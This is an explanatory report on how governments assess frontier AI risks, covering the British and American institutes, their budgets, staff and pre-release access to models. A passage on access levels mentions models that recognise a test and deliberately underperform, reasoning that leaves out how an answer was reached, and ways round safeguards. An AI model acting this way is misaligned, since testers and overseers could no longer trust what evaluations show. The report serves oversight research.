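# Government capacity to assess AI risks: institutes, regulators and summits

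## What government capacity to assess AI means, and which bodies have it

Government capacity to assess AI risks is a state's ability to find out for itself how dangerous an advanced AI system is, and to act on the answer. It matters most for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable at the time. Only a few companies, usually called developers, train these models, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

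A developer knows far more about its model than any government does. Its staff watched the model train, hold its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), and test it before outsiders can use it. Until 2023 no government could check those tests. In a speech that October, reported by Tech Monitor, Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, complained that "the only people testing the safety of AI are the very organisations developing it". He added, according to the UK government's published text, *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), that even the developers do not always understand what their models could become capable of. Fuller disclosure would help governments learn what developers know, but someone would still have to run tests to find out what developers don't know about their own models.

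*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), from the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, argues that governments should test AI models. Developers do safety research, the department wrote, but to no common standard, and a public tester is free from commercial pressure. Some tests also need secrets that only states hold, such as what a weapons programme would find useful. The department warned that the tests might not find the limits of a model's abilities or prove that its safeguards work.

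The body the department founded was a safety institute. Safety institutes are state-backed technical organisations that test and research advanced AI, usually without power to regulate it. Their main tool is the evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold. The department's first list of subjects covered help with cybercrime and chemical or biological weapons, harms to society such as manipulation and discrimination, the strength of safeguards, and the loss of human control over a system.

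### The parts of capacity

Government capacity to assess AI consists of resources, access, testing, influence on decisions, and legal power. An institute with a good laboratory can still be useless if it lacks some of these. A hypothetical example shows what each part contributes.

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in three weeks. Its engineers suspect that the model is unusually good at finding flaws in the software that runs water-treatment plants, but none of them has ever worked in a plant, so they cannot tell whether the flaws matter. To assess the risk, the government's institute needs someone who can tell, enough computing power for thousands of attempts, and a mock plant for the model to attack. Without these resources, the institute could not assess the risk even if the developer handed over the model tomorrow.

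An institute with staff and a mock plant but no early access to the model first sees it on release day, at the same time as everyone else, including criminals. Pre-deployment access, a tester's use of a model before the public can use it, gives the institute its three-week head start. A tester who can use the model only with its safeguards on learns how well they work, but little about what the model can do without them. A company that grants access as a favour can also withhold it. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had kept its latest model from the British institute, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. A Cabinet Office spokesperson replied that the institute was still working closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release the previous week.

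Once the institute has people and access, it tests the model on the mock plant, and the model fails to reach the pumps. A hurried team stops there and reports good news. A more careful team gives the model better tools and more time, and it reaches the pumps on the fourth day. The hurried team's finding is worse than no finding, because ministers will rely on it. In 2023 the British department listed evaluators' tendency to underestimate what a system can do among the institute's research problems.

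The finding then has to reach someone who can act on it. The developer could hold back the release or strengthen the safeguards, the water companies could patch their software, and a minister could warn them to do so. The institute's influence depends partly on individuals rather than procedures. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both the prime minister's adviser on AI and the chief technology officer of the British institute, as the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) records, so a worrying result could reach him quickly. Formal advice can also move quickly. The AI Security Institute (2026) addressed a letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November, and the next day he read a parliamentary committee its main conclusion, that AI capabilities could, on the present course, outrun the ability to oversee and control them.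 The institute said it was highly uncertain of this, and judging by The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, Burnham read out that uncertainty too.

Last, the developer may read the report on the water plants, disagree with it, and release the model on schedule. If the institute has only advisory powers, it can do nothing more. Legal power would let a public body demand the model or the documents behind it, even if the company had declined to share them, and under some laws stop the release. But legal power cannot make up for a lack of staff. The British minister for AI, Narayan (2026), drew this lesson in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* from the early factory laws, which did little for children in the mills because the state could not enforce them. Parliament created an inspectorate in 1833, with four inspectors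 for thousands of mills. Narayan told this history partly to praise his own institute, but the lesson applies to AI too, because a power to stop dangerous releases is of little use to officials who cannot tell which releases are dangerous.

### The British institute

The oldest of these bodies began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government soon renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce. Its job was both to study the risks of advanced AI and to find uses for AI in public services and build up the country's strength in the field. The government separated these two jobs in November 2023, at the close of its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The new AI Safety Institute took over the research and evaluations, while the work of promoting AI stayed with civil servants in the science department (Markson, 2023, *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*).

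The institute's mission was "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology made clear that the institute was not a regulator, would not certify any system as safe, and would not be responsible for decisions to release one. These limits were deliberate. Sunak had asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand, and his government chose to build that understanding first.

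In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, keeping the initials AISI (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*). He said its scientists were looking into chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and the ways AI could undermine human control, and were not looking into freedom of speech or deciding what counts as bias.

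The institute's mandate looks narrower since the change of name, though not by as much as Kyle's speech suggests. The OECD, in its online register of AI policies, describes the mandate as broader, taking in cyber threats and the hostile use of AI, but the 2023 list already included cybercrime and the security of safeguards. That list also included biased outputs and systemic discrimination, which Kyle later ruled out. In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute's research areas still included the influence of AI on people's views and the resilience of society as AI spreads.

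In July 2026 Burnham, the new prime minister, broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The science portfolio went to the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, but under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, responsibility for the institute went to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government. The UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* places the institute more exactly in the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, a new unit that also houses the prime minister's own staff. The unit also includes an AI Taskforce whose remit is growth and the adoption of AI in public services. The institute's testers now work close to the prime minister, who makes the decisions, and to colleagues whose success depends on wider and faster adoption of AI.

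The prime minister has since asked the institute to publish proposals for international standards, and has offered its expertise to other countries and to developers who want an independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Developers may turn down the offer.

### The American institute

The United States founded its AI Safety Institute in the same month as Britain. The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Department of Commerce. Its job was to support the duties that President Biden's executive order of October 2023 gave the department, according to Nextgov's *NIST unveils strategic vision for AI safety work* (2024). Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, promised in the notes to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* that the two institutes would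 work "in lockstep". The US Department of Commerce said the American strategy of May 2024 rested on two principles, that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science.

The US and British institutes diverged in June 2025, when the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced that the US institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick, Raimondo's successor, complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security, and the new name dropped the word "safety". CAISI was to continue testing, making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The British argument from state secrets therefore applies less to CAISI, although it was also to work with the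 defence and intelligence agencies. The examples of risks did not include loss of human control, a priority in London.

CAISI was also to assess adversaries' AI systems, including any hidden backdoors, to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and to secure American dominance of international standards.

Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, responded calmly to the announcement. In a statement published in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, he said that the core mission had continued under a new name and that lawmakers now had to give the centre enough resources and authority. He was right that the testing had continued, but he did not address the awkwardness of asking one body both to judge American models and to promote them abroad.

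The next renaming changed much less. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", as the US Department of Commerce's *Super Intelligence* explains, and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The mission in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far beyond human ability. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* points out that under the order the term means whatever federal law already counted as artificial intelligence, at least until officials propose a new definition. CAISSI assesses current models, and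 one recent assessment covered GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026.

A plan reported in October 2026 could matter more than either new title. The White House intended to bring in three senior CAISSI officials, who would answer to the president's science and cyber advisers, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relayed a report by the news site The Information. An unnamed White House official blamed poor coordination with the Department of Commerce. If the move goes ahead, it will, like the British one in July, give the head of government more direct access to test results but make the testers less independent of that person's wishes.

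### Advisers, AI regulators and sector regulators

Other countries copied the British model. The OECD names institutes in Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore, which joined the British and American ones in an international network. The European Union instead has the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, which set it up in 2024. The office enforces the rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act, the Union's general law on AI.

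AISI and CAISSI are technical advisers. They can test a model and report their findings to a developer or a minister, but the developer may ignore their advice. The EU AI Office is an AI regulator, which means it deals only with AI and has a statute to enforce. The danger is that it will have powers it lacks the expertise to use, a problem Narayan saw in the factory laws.

A sector regulator is an existing body that oversees one industry or kind of harm, such as finance, medicines, communications or data protection, and it deals with AI when AI appears in its field. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, shows how strong such a body can be. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) reports that by early 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,250 devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them in radiology. Rost divides accountability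 into information about what the overseen party does, a forum that can make that party justify itself, and a power to impose consequences. The FDA has all three, because it reviews devices before sale and collects reports of harm afterwards, its advisory committees question the evidence in public, and it can recall a device or withdraw its authorisation.

All this works, in Rost's account, because FDA reviewers can still judge the products they receive. Most are narrow systems trained for a single task, and the agency had not authorised any device built on generative AI. Rost argues more generally that oversight requires overseers who can independently evaluate what they oversee, which is hard to dispute, and that this condition weakens as systems grow more capable. He scored six oversight arrangements himself and offers the pattern as a hypothesis, because the weakest arrangements in his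 sample also happen to govern the most capable systems.

Sector regulators also have a problem that expertise alone would not solve. They have authority over how their industry uses a model, but often none over the company that trained it. In the invented case, a water regulator might order every treatment plant in the country to patch its software by Friday, but it could not make the developer delay the model's release until then.

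## Money, staff and computing power

Safety institutes have to pay for specialists, computing power and tests built by experts. They also need secure premises for work that draws on state secrets. Specialists cost the most. In 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, worked out in detail what CAISI would have to spend to do everything the Trump administration had asked of it.

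### What an institute has to buy

IFP started from a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025. With benefits and support, each person on that salary costs the government about $350,000 a year. IFP added 10% for other overheads, then added 10% of the new total for contractors and grants and 8% of it for computing. At these ratios, a budget of $15m, roughly what CAISI had in 2026, pays for about 33 people and $1m of computing. IFP acknowledges that using one salary for everyone overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior researchers.

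Senior researchers are hard to hire because the people who can find a frontier model's dangerous abilities can also get jobs at the company that trained it. NIST, CAISI's parent body, can pay above the ordinary ceiling by creating special posts for senior scientists or by hiring into the "excepted service", which is exempt from the usual federal recruitment rules. It can also borrow staff from universities and similar bodies under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, and from other agencies without charge. IFP considers such loans a stopgap that could not sustain even a small centre.

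The AI Security Institute (AISI) describes itself as a start-up inside government, and by mid-2026 it had more than 100 technical staff. It says its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

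How much computing an institute needs depends partly on whose model it is testing. A closed model runs on its developer's machines, so the tester mainly needs an account and permission to use it heavily. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but the tester has to find machines to run it on. Research into safeguards also needs machines. AISI has priority access to public computing worth more than £1.5bn, though that figure is the value of the machines, not money AISI can spend. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* records the launch of one such machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, and a commitment of £2bn to expand public computing twentyfold by 2030. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that another, in Edinburgh, will cost up to £750m and serve scientists in every British university. Priority is valuable on shared machines because tests of a model due for release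 within weeks cannot wait for other research projects to finish.

IFP estimates that building tests and standards, the largest of the four programmes, would cost $24.6m a year. Running the tests and watching the field would cost $13.7m, sharing findings and working on international standards $10.2m, and bringing in outside expertise $3.5m. For chemical, biological and nuclear risks, IFP expects CAISSI to build tests with the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security, which already employ the weapons experts. It also assumes that a finished set of tests can run for many years before it needs a major update, so the engineers can move on to other work. That looks optimistic, because once every new model passes a test, the results no longer show differences between models and somebody has to build a harder test.

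Institutes can also pay outsiders to do research. AISI has put more than £15m into grants, which lets it use university scientists who would not join the civil service. It still needs staff who can judge the quality of their work.

Tests that use secret knowledge of weapons require staff with security clearance, and rooms and computers where officials may lawfully handle that knowledge. Borrowing secure premises is easier than building them. Some American lawmakers have considered moving CAISI out of the Department of Commerce, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer. One candidate is the Department of Energy, which has its own national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies.

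### The British budget

The British government started its taskforce in 2023 with £100m. By the financial year 2025/26, AISI, the institute that grew out of it, had an annual budget of £66m. In October 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) published its research plans to the end of the decade, which include £60m a year for AISI from 2026/27 to 2029/30, or £240m in all. According to a footnote, the money is "to maintain current operations".

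The plan cut AISI's budget by 9% in its first year and then held it flat while prices rose. Over the same period, DSIT planned to raise the annual budget of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds speculative science, from £184m to £400m. DSIT called its figures a guide, and in mid-2026 AISI still gave its funding as £66m a year. Even so, ministers in 2025 evidently expected the institute to stay the same size while the models it tested improved.

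In the October 2026 Budget, the chancellor, John Healey, gave AISI an additional £120m to test new systems and develop technical standards. The trade association techUK, which had asked for the money on behalf of industry, welcomed it in *Budget Bytes* (2026).

It is unclear how much this adds each year, which an institute needs to know when deciding whether to offer permanent jobs. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives no dates for the £120m, although it spreads £23m for a new AI Economics Institute over three years. If AISI's money also covers three years, from April 2027 to the end of the existing plan, it adds £40m a year and raises the annual budget to about £100m. Over five years, it would add £24m a year.

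Other new bodies will want some of the same people. The Budget also funded a £70m centre to find weaknesses in the country's computer systems and, as Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports, a £40m National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents in which AI agents go rogue. Both need staff who understand how frontier models behave, and Britain has few of them.

### The American budget

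Congress gave CAISI $10m for fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The centre also had a $10m loan, spread over 2025 and 2026, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances improvements to government technology. The appropriation plus half the loan makes the $15m that IFP and others quote. In April 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations wrote to Congress to ask for more money (ARI, 2026). The appropriation is a small part of NIST's total budget, which they put at $1.85bn, including $55m for AI research and measurement.

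For fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, the White House asked Congress for $27m. IFP thinks $26m would buy a "limited" centre that could run basic tests for the most serious risks but would have little time for industry or foreign partners. An "equipped" centre that could do all its assigned work would cost $84m. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, told a hearing in July 2026 that the centre probably needed closer to $100m a year.

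Obernolte's own bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would authorise much less, at $20m a year. It would also write CAISSI into law, so that no administration could abolish it by memo. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June. Transformer's sources in Congress said that the House Appropriations Committee had set a ceiling of $20m, and that a procedural rule keeps bills from exceeding it. FedScoop gives a different reason for the failure to raise the figure, reporting that Obernolte offered an amendment for $100m but withdrew it because nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. The two accounts are compatible, since a sponsor who cannot get more money has good reason to say he is still working out how much to request.

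Even $20m would not be certain, because an authorisation only permits spending and Congress must pass a separate appropriation to provide the money. The Great American AI Act, a broader draft that Obernolte wrote with the Democrat Lori Trahan, would authorise $100m, which would also need an appropriation.

The administration could raise CAISI's budget from $15m to $84m without waiting for Congress. NIST's main research account holds about $1.1bn, and IFP estimates that the agency's leaders can reallocate roughly 70% of it. The increase would take about 9% of that flexible money. NIST's other laboratories would lose the same amount, which may be why nobody has done it. CAISI's small budget therefore reflects the executive branch's priorities as well as a failure of Congress.

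### How far apart the two institutes are

Published comparisons of the two budgets disagree. Transformer gave AISI almost six times CAISSI's funding, while Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026) put the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. The difference comes from what each counted. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converted the £120m into $161m, which implies a rate of about $1.34 to the pound. At that rate the possible ratios are these:

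| AISI's annual budget | Against CAISSI's $10m appropriation | Against $15m, with half the loan |
|---|---|---|
| £66m (2025/26), about $88m | 8.8 times | 5.9 times |
| £60m (plan for 2026/27), about $80m | 8.0 times | 5.4 times |

Transformer's ratio is consistent with comparing the larger British budget with $15m, and the Associated Press's is consistent with comparing the smaller one with $10m. None of the four ratios includes the additional £120m.

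Comparing budgets leaves out some of each institute's resources. AISI's access to public supercomputers comes on top of its budget, so the gap in computing power may be wider than the budgets indicate. CAISI, however, is part of NIST and can call on its other AI researchers. Transformer also reported that AISI had more than three times as many staff as CAISI, a smaller gap than the one in funding.

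IFP's $84m is almost the same as the British budget of £66m, but the two figures were bound to be close because IFP checked its staffing estimates against AISI's. The match therefore doesn't prove that $84m is about right. IFP also signed ARI's letter to Congress and has an interest in a larger centre. Its estimate is useful mainly because it gives a price for each task, so a sceptic can remove the tasks that seem unnecessary and see what the rest would cost.

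Britain's extra funding may already be producing results. Transformer noted that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models listed several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. This is weak evidence that funding explains the difference, because access and politics also differ between the two countries.

Both institutes are small compared with the companies they test. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic promised a single new British laboratory up to £200m in credits for using their models. That is more than AISI's planned budget for three years and, at about $268m, nearly 27 times CAISSI's annual appropriation. Credits cost the companies less than their face value, because the models are already built, but the offer still shows how much two developers can give to a project outside their main business.

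### Institutes in other countries

Setting up an institute is easier than equipping it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) used public information up to the end of August 2026 to assess how ready 24 countries were to deal with frontier AI risks. Most did relatively well on institutions and organisation but worse on technical evaluation and on verifying that developers comply. The assessment counts published arrangements, so it overrates countries that announce more than they build, and the technical weakness may be greater than it appears. The report came out under the World Internet Conference, and employees of several AI developers contributed to it.

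*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) compares the institutes in more detail. It uses the published records of three joint tests by the international network of institutes to identify who designed the tests and who ran the models. Singapore's institute had the means to do both. In a test of how models behave in different languages, it ran the models for all ten languages on its own platform and wrote the guide for the people who labelled the answers. France and South Korea ran tests or variations of them in a later exercise on AI agents.

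Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a mandate lasting several years, but public records show no dedicated computing power. Its staff wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the exercise on agents, and the institutes leading the exercise ran them. Canada is far richer, but the records do not show its institute running a model in any of the three exercises either. The Canadian staff translated and labelled material and wrote the analyses for Cantonese and Farsi.

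So national income does not determine what an institute can do. Adan and colleagues add that the documents cannot show whether Canada or Kenya chose its role or had no alternative. A country might sensibly specialise in languages and leave the computing to Singapore, but it would then depend on Singapore to repeat a test or to run one that no other member cared about.

### Why project money runs out

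The same researchers studied twelve AI evaluation projects concerned with Africa, carried out between late 2022 and the end of 2025. All twelve relied on temporary resources: research grants, free credits from cloud companies, or a place in another organization's exercise. The team behind IrokoBench, a set of tests in African languages, had to apply separately to five short-term sources for computing power. Some of the work was very good. Sunbird AI in Uganda, with a grant from the Hewlett Foundation, controlled its own tests, data and publication.

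The projects could not continue after their grants ended. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model has become more dangerous has to test it again after each update, ideally with people who remember the previous test. A grant pays for one round of testing, after which the staff find other work and the computing credits expire. When the next model comes out, a new team starts over with another grant application. Adan and colleagues conclude that standing capacity needs dedicated computing, a permanent team and a mandate of several years, and that none of the twelve projects documented all three.

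Money for computers alone would not have fixed this. One of the twelve cases, a study of fetal ultrasound led from Barcelona, ran on a single consumer-grade graphics chip. Hospitals in five African countries supplied the scans, but they lacked the expertise and institutional position to design the study or analyse its results. Twelve cases cannot establish a general law, and the authors acknowledge that their definition of independence already includes the ability to repeat a test. Still, the mechanism is easy to follow and is not specific to Africa.

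A third of CAISSI's money in 2026 came from a two-year loan. IFP notes that the lending fund had made the loan for a narrower purpose than the centre's present work. A manager cannot prudently use such money to hire a permanent biologist. AISI's four-year funding plan was less generous than its supporters wanted, but it let the institute make commitments to its staff.

### Staff who leave for higher pay

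Companies can outbid a government for the few people who are good at this work. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the July hearing that such experts could easily earn more in the private sector. If they leave after a year or two, developers benefit from training that the public paid for.

Kratsios's answer was to plan for staff turnover, with an organisation that recruits talented people for "tours of duty". One advantage is that experience of frontier models goes out of date quickly, so someone who left a developer last month may know more about current training methods than someone who left five years ago. People also accept lower pay for work they think is important. In July 2026 CAISSI's head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who had once led OpenAI's work on alignment, the problem of getting models to do what people intend.

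Short tours have two drawbacks that Kratsios's answer leaves out. First, a tester who expects to work for a developer next year has a reason not to annoy it this year. A rule against taking such jobs would remove the temptation, but it would also put off many of the best applicants. Second, an institute loses knowledge when staff leave, as it does when project funding ends. It can cope with a lot of turnover among its engineers if a core of permanent staff keeps the tests and records and knows why last year's result was wrong.

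Higher pay would help to hold that core together, and the American exemptions allow some of it. But people also leave for reasons other than pay. CAISI lost two directors in 2026, and the White House dismissed the first within days of his appointment. Transformer suggests that a firm basis in law might help the centre attract talent. Scientists choosing between a developer and a government office will consider whether the office will still exist in two years, as well as the salary.

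### Resources from the developers

The £200m in credits from OpenAI and Anthropic will go to the AI Biosecurity Lab, which the Budget founded to use AI to detect biological threats. The government is contributing £100m. Paul, in *UK to build £300m AI ‘biosecurity lab’ to defend against future pandemics*, reported a £300m project with two-thirds of its backing from the two companies. That overstates their share, because credits cannot pay for salaries or equipment, but it does show how much of the lab's work will rely on their models.

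A body that relies on a company's gifts may hesitate to offend it, even if nobody at the company makes a threat. Adan and colleagues describe how researchers who depend on industry resources feel unspoken pressure to avoid findings that might cost them future access. In their scheme, an evaluator with a philanthropic grant controls its resources for as long as the grant lasts, while one with credits from a provider has only partial control because the provider may withdraw them.

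Accepting the credits is defensible because the lab's task is to find dangerous pathogens, while AISI is responsible for assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The lab can accept donated tools and still do its work honestly. It also has £100m that the companies do not control and a partnership with Google DeepMind, so it could turn to another supplier if one of the donors cut it off. If it refused the credits, it would have to pay full price for the same models or work without them.

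The reply holds only while the laboratory's research stays separate from assessing the models' risks, and that may be difficult. Biologists who use frontier models every day will learn a lot about whether those models could help someone make a weapon, and ministers will want their advice. The biologists would then be giving an opinion on products that their donors supply free. The government could reduce this conflict of interest by fixing the credits for several years, barring the companies from withdrawing them over an unwelcome finding, and keeping the right to publish.

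Smaller gifts raise the same issue. In January 2026 the British government used $1m from Meta to place a group of AI specialists in public services for a year, according to DSIT's *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services*. In the United States, a bill called the EPIC Act would create a foundation through which companies and philanthropies could fund fellowships and other projects at NIST. Money given through a foundation is safer than credits if the donor cannot choose the project or take the money back. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give CAISSI more public funding and support, the Associated Press reported, but a tester funded by public appropriation has no obligation to a developer, even one that lobbied for the money.

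## How institutes get access to models

Before a frontier model is released, the only copies are on machines that its developer controls, so even an institute with money and staff cannot test the model until the developer grants access. The EU AI Office has legal powers to demand access, but the British and American institutes depend on agreements with developers, who may refuse.

### The steps of a voluntary arrangement

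The institute and the developer first sign a standing agreement. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to give the American institute access to their major new models before and after public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The word "major" is open to interpretation, and the developer interprets it first, because the institute may not know that a model exists until the company mentions it.

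When a model is nearly ready, the developer opens accounts for the testers, who send the model tasks over a network, much as a customer would. They may also get technical documents and an engineer to call when something breaks. The engineer is especially useful when a model fails a test. The model may lack the ability, or the testers may have set up its tools badly, and the people who trained it are well placed to tell which.

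The testing window is usually short because developers earn nothing from a model until they release it. They also tend to keep adjusting the model while outsiders test it, so the results may apply to a slightly different version from the one the public gets.

Developers worry about leaks of a model's abilities or the methods behind it, and institutes worry about leaks of their test questions, some of which draw on classified knowledge of weapons. If the model runs on the developer's machines, the questions pass through the developer's systems, and the two sides have to settle whether the company may record them. A company that kept the questions could also train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the test would then no longer measure that model's abilities accurately.

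Testers then report the problems they found while the developer can still fix them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities through tests before release. The developer decides which vulnerabilities to fix, and the testers need further access to check that a fix works.

Publication is the last step, and the one on which developers' and institutes' interests differ most. Developers would rather not have their models' weaknesses publicized, but if an institute never publishes, the public has to take its competence on trust. The Congressional Research Service notes that the American agreements of 2024 did not provide for public transparency about the tests. Even a contractual right to publish would not have guaranteed publication, because in June 2026 the administration itself stopped CAISI from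 publishing its assessments.

### Levels of access

A tester who uses a model through its ordinary interface can find out whether a member of the public could get dangerous help from the version on sale. This level of access suits tests of safeguards, but if the model refuses to attack a mock water plant, the tester cannot tell whether it could have succeeded.

Testing a version without safeguards shows what a model is able to do. This matters even when the public version is well guarded, because users find ways round safeguards and a thief might steal the model. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and many add separate filters that block suspicious questions and answers. A developer can switch off the filters for one account, but the refusals are part of the model itself, and removing them takes further training. A tester who has only the filters off may therefore still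 mistake a refusal for an inability. Under the American agreements of May 2026, developers may supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. That wording does not require them to do so.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but developers often show customers only a summary. A tester who can read the full reasoning learns more from a failure. The model may have misunderstood the task or given up one step from the end, in which case better tools might help it succeed. It may also have recognised the test and deliberately underperformed, which the answer alone would not show. The reasoning is useful evidence of why a model acted as it did, but not proof, because it can leave out how the model actually reached its answer.

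Institutes can use a developer's internal documents to learn things they can't reliably learn by prompting the model, such as whether the training data contained the answers to a test, what the developer's own staff found, and whether employees already use the model without the safeguards that the public will get. But the developer writes these documents and chooses which ones to hand over.

Access to a model's weights gives the tester the most freedom. With the weights on its own machines, an institute can keep its questions secret, examine the model's internal workings, and repeat a test years later on the same version. It can also retrain the model to find out what someone who stole it could do with it. Developers guard weights closely because anyone who obtains them can run the model without permission. An institute that held several companies' weights would be an attractive target for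 a foreign intelligence service, and the Congressional Research Service raises a similar worry about collecting sensitive model details in federal systems. As a compromise, the developer can retrain or inspect the model on its own machines at the tester's request, though the tester then has to trust the developer to do it properly.

No single level of access makes the others unnecessary. An institute with the weights but no documents would still not know what happened during training. For most questions about dangerous abilities, however, a version of the model without safeguards and with visible reasoning would give testers much of what they need, and the developer could provide it without handing over the weights.

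### The American agreements

Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements with the American institute until 5 May 2026, when it signed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The institute had also renegotiated the two older agreements to fit President Trump's AI Action Plan, according to Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026). Meta was not among the five companies.

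Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from the White House's earlier preference for rapid innovation without guardrails. The tone certainly changed, but in substance CAISI extended to three more companies an arrangement that two others had accepted under President Biden.

Within a week, the Department of Commerce removed the details from its website. On 11 May the link led to an error message, and later it redirected to CAISI's own site, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The deleted page had said that government scientists would check the models for vulnerability to cyber-attack, military misuse and flaws affecting national security, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*. Transformer reported that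 the department gave no explanation.

The reason may have been trivial, since departments often tidy their websites. There is also no evidence that the agreements lapsed, and in July Transformer's sources said that CAISI was still testing frontier models. But the agreements had no statute behind them, so outsiders had little except the announcement to help them judge whether the companies and the centre were honouring them.

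### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which set up a second route to early access. The order puts other agencies in charge of this route: the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts signals intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks. They must consult the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST, but the order does not mention CAISI. Transformer heard that CAISI would still play a "crucial" part.

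The order deals with one danger, the use of AI for hacking. It required the three agencies to build classified tests for this danger and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models cross the threshold, after consulting other officials. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether its unfinished model was covered and, if it was, give the government access. The developer and the government would then choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, to receive the model early and use it to strengthen their defences. The order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

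The government gets access to a model for "up to 30 days" before the developer releases it to trusted partners. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) described the period as running up to publication, but under the order's text it ends at the earlier release to partners, so officials could have the model more than 30 days before the public does. The order sets no minimum, so a developer who offered three days would comply. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. Trump rejected it in May, hours before he was due to sign, saying that he did not want to endanger the American lead over China. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, welcomed the cut because developers could now comply without delaying their releases. By that reasoning, the companies' release schedules determined the length of the window, rather than the time needed for a thorough test.

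Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute think tank, objected that a developer can decline to join the programme but cannot refuse the label, which the NSA assigns using tests that outsiders cannot see or contest. His concern about secrecy is fair, but a developer that declines has little to fear before release, because the NSA can hardly measure a model it cannot use. After release, the order attaches no legal duty to the label.

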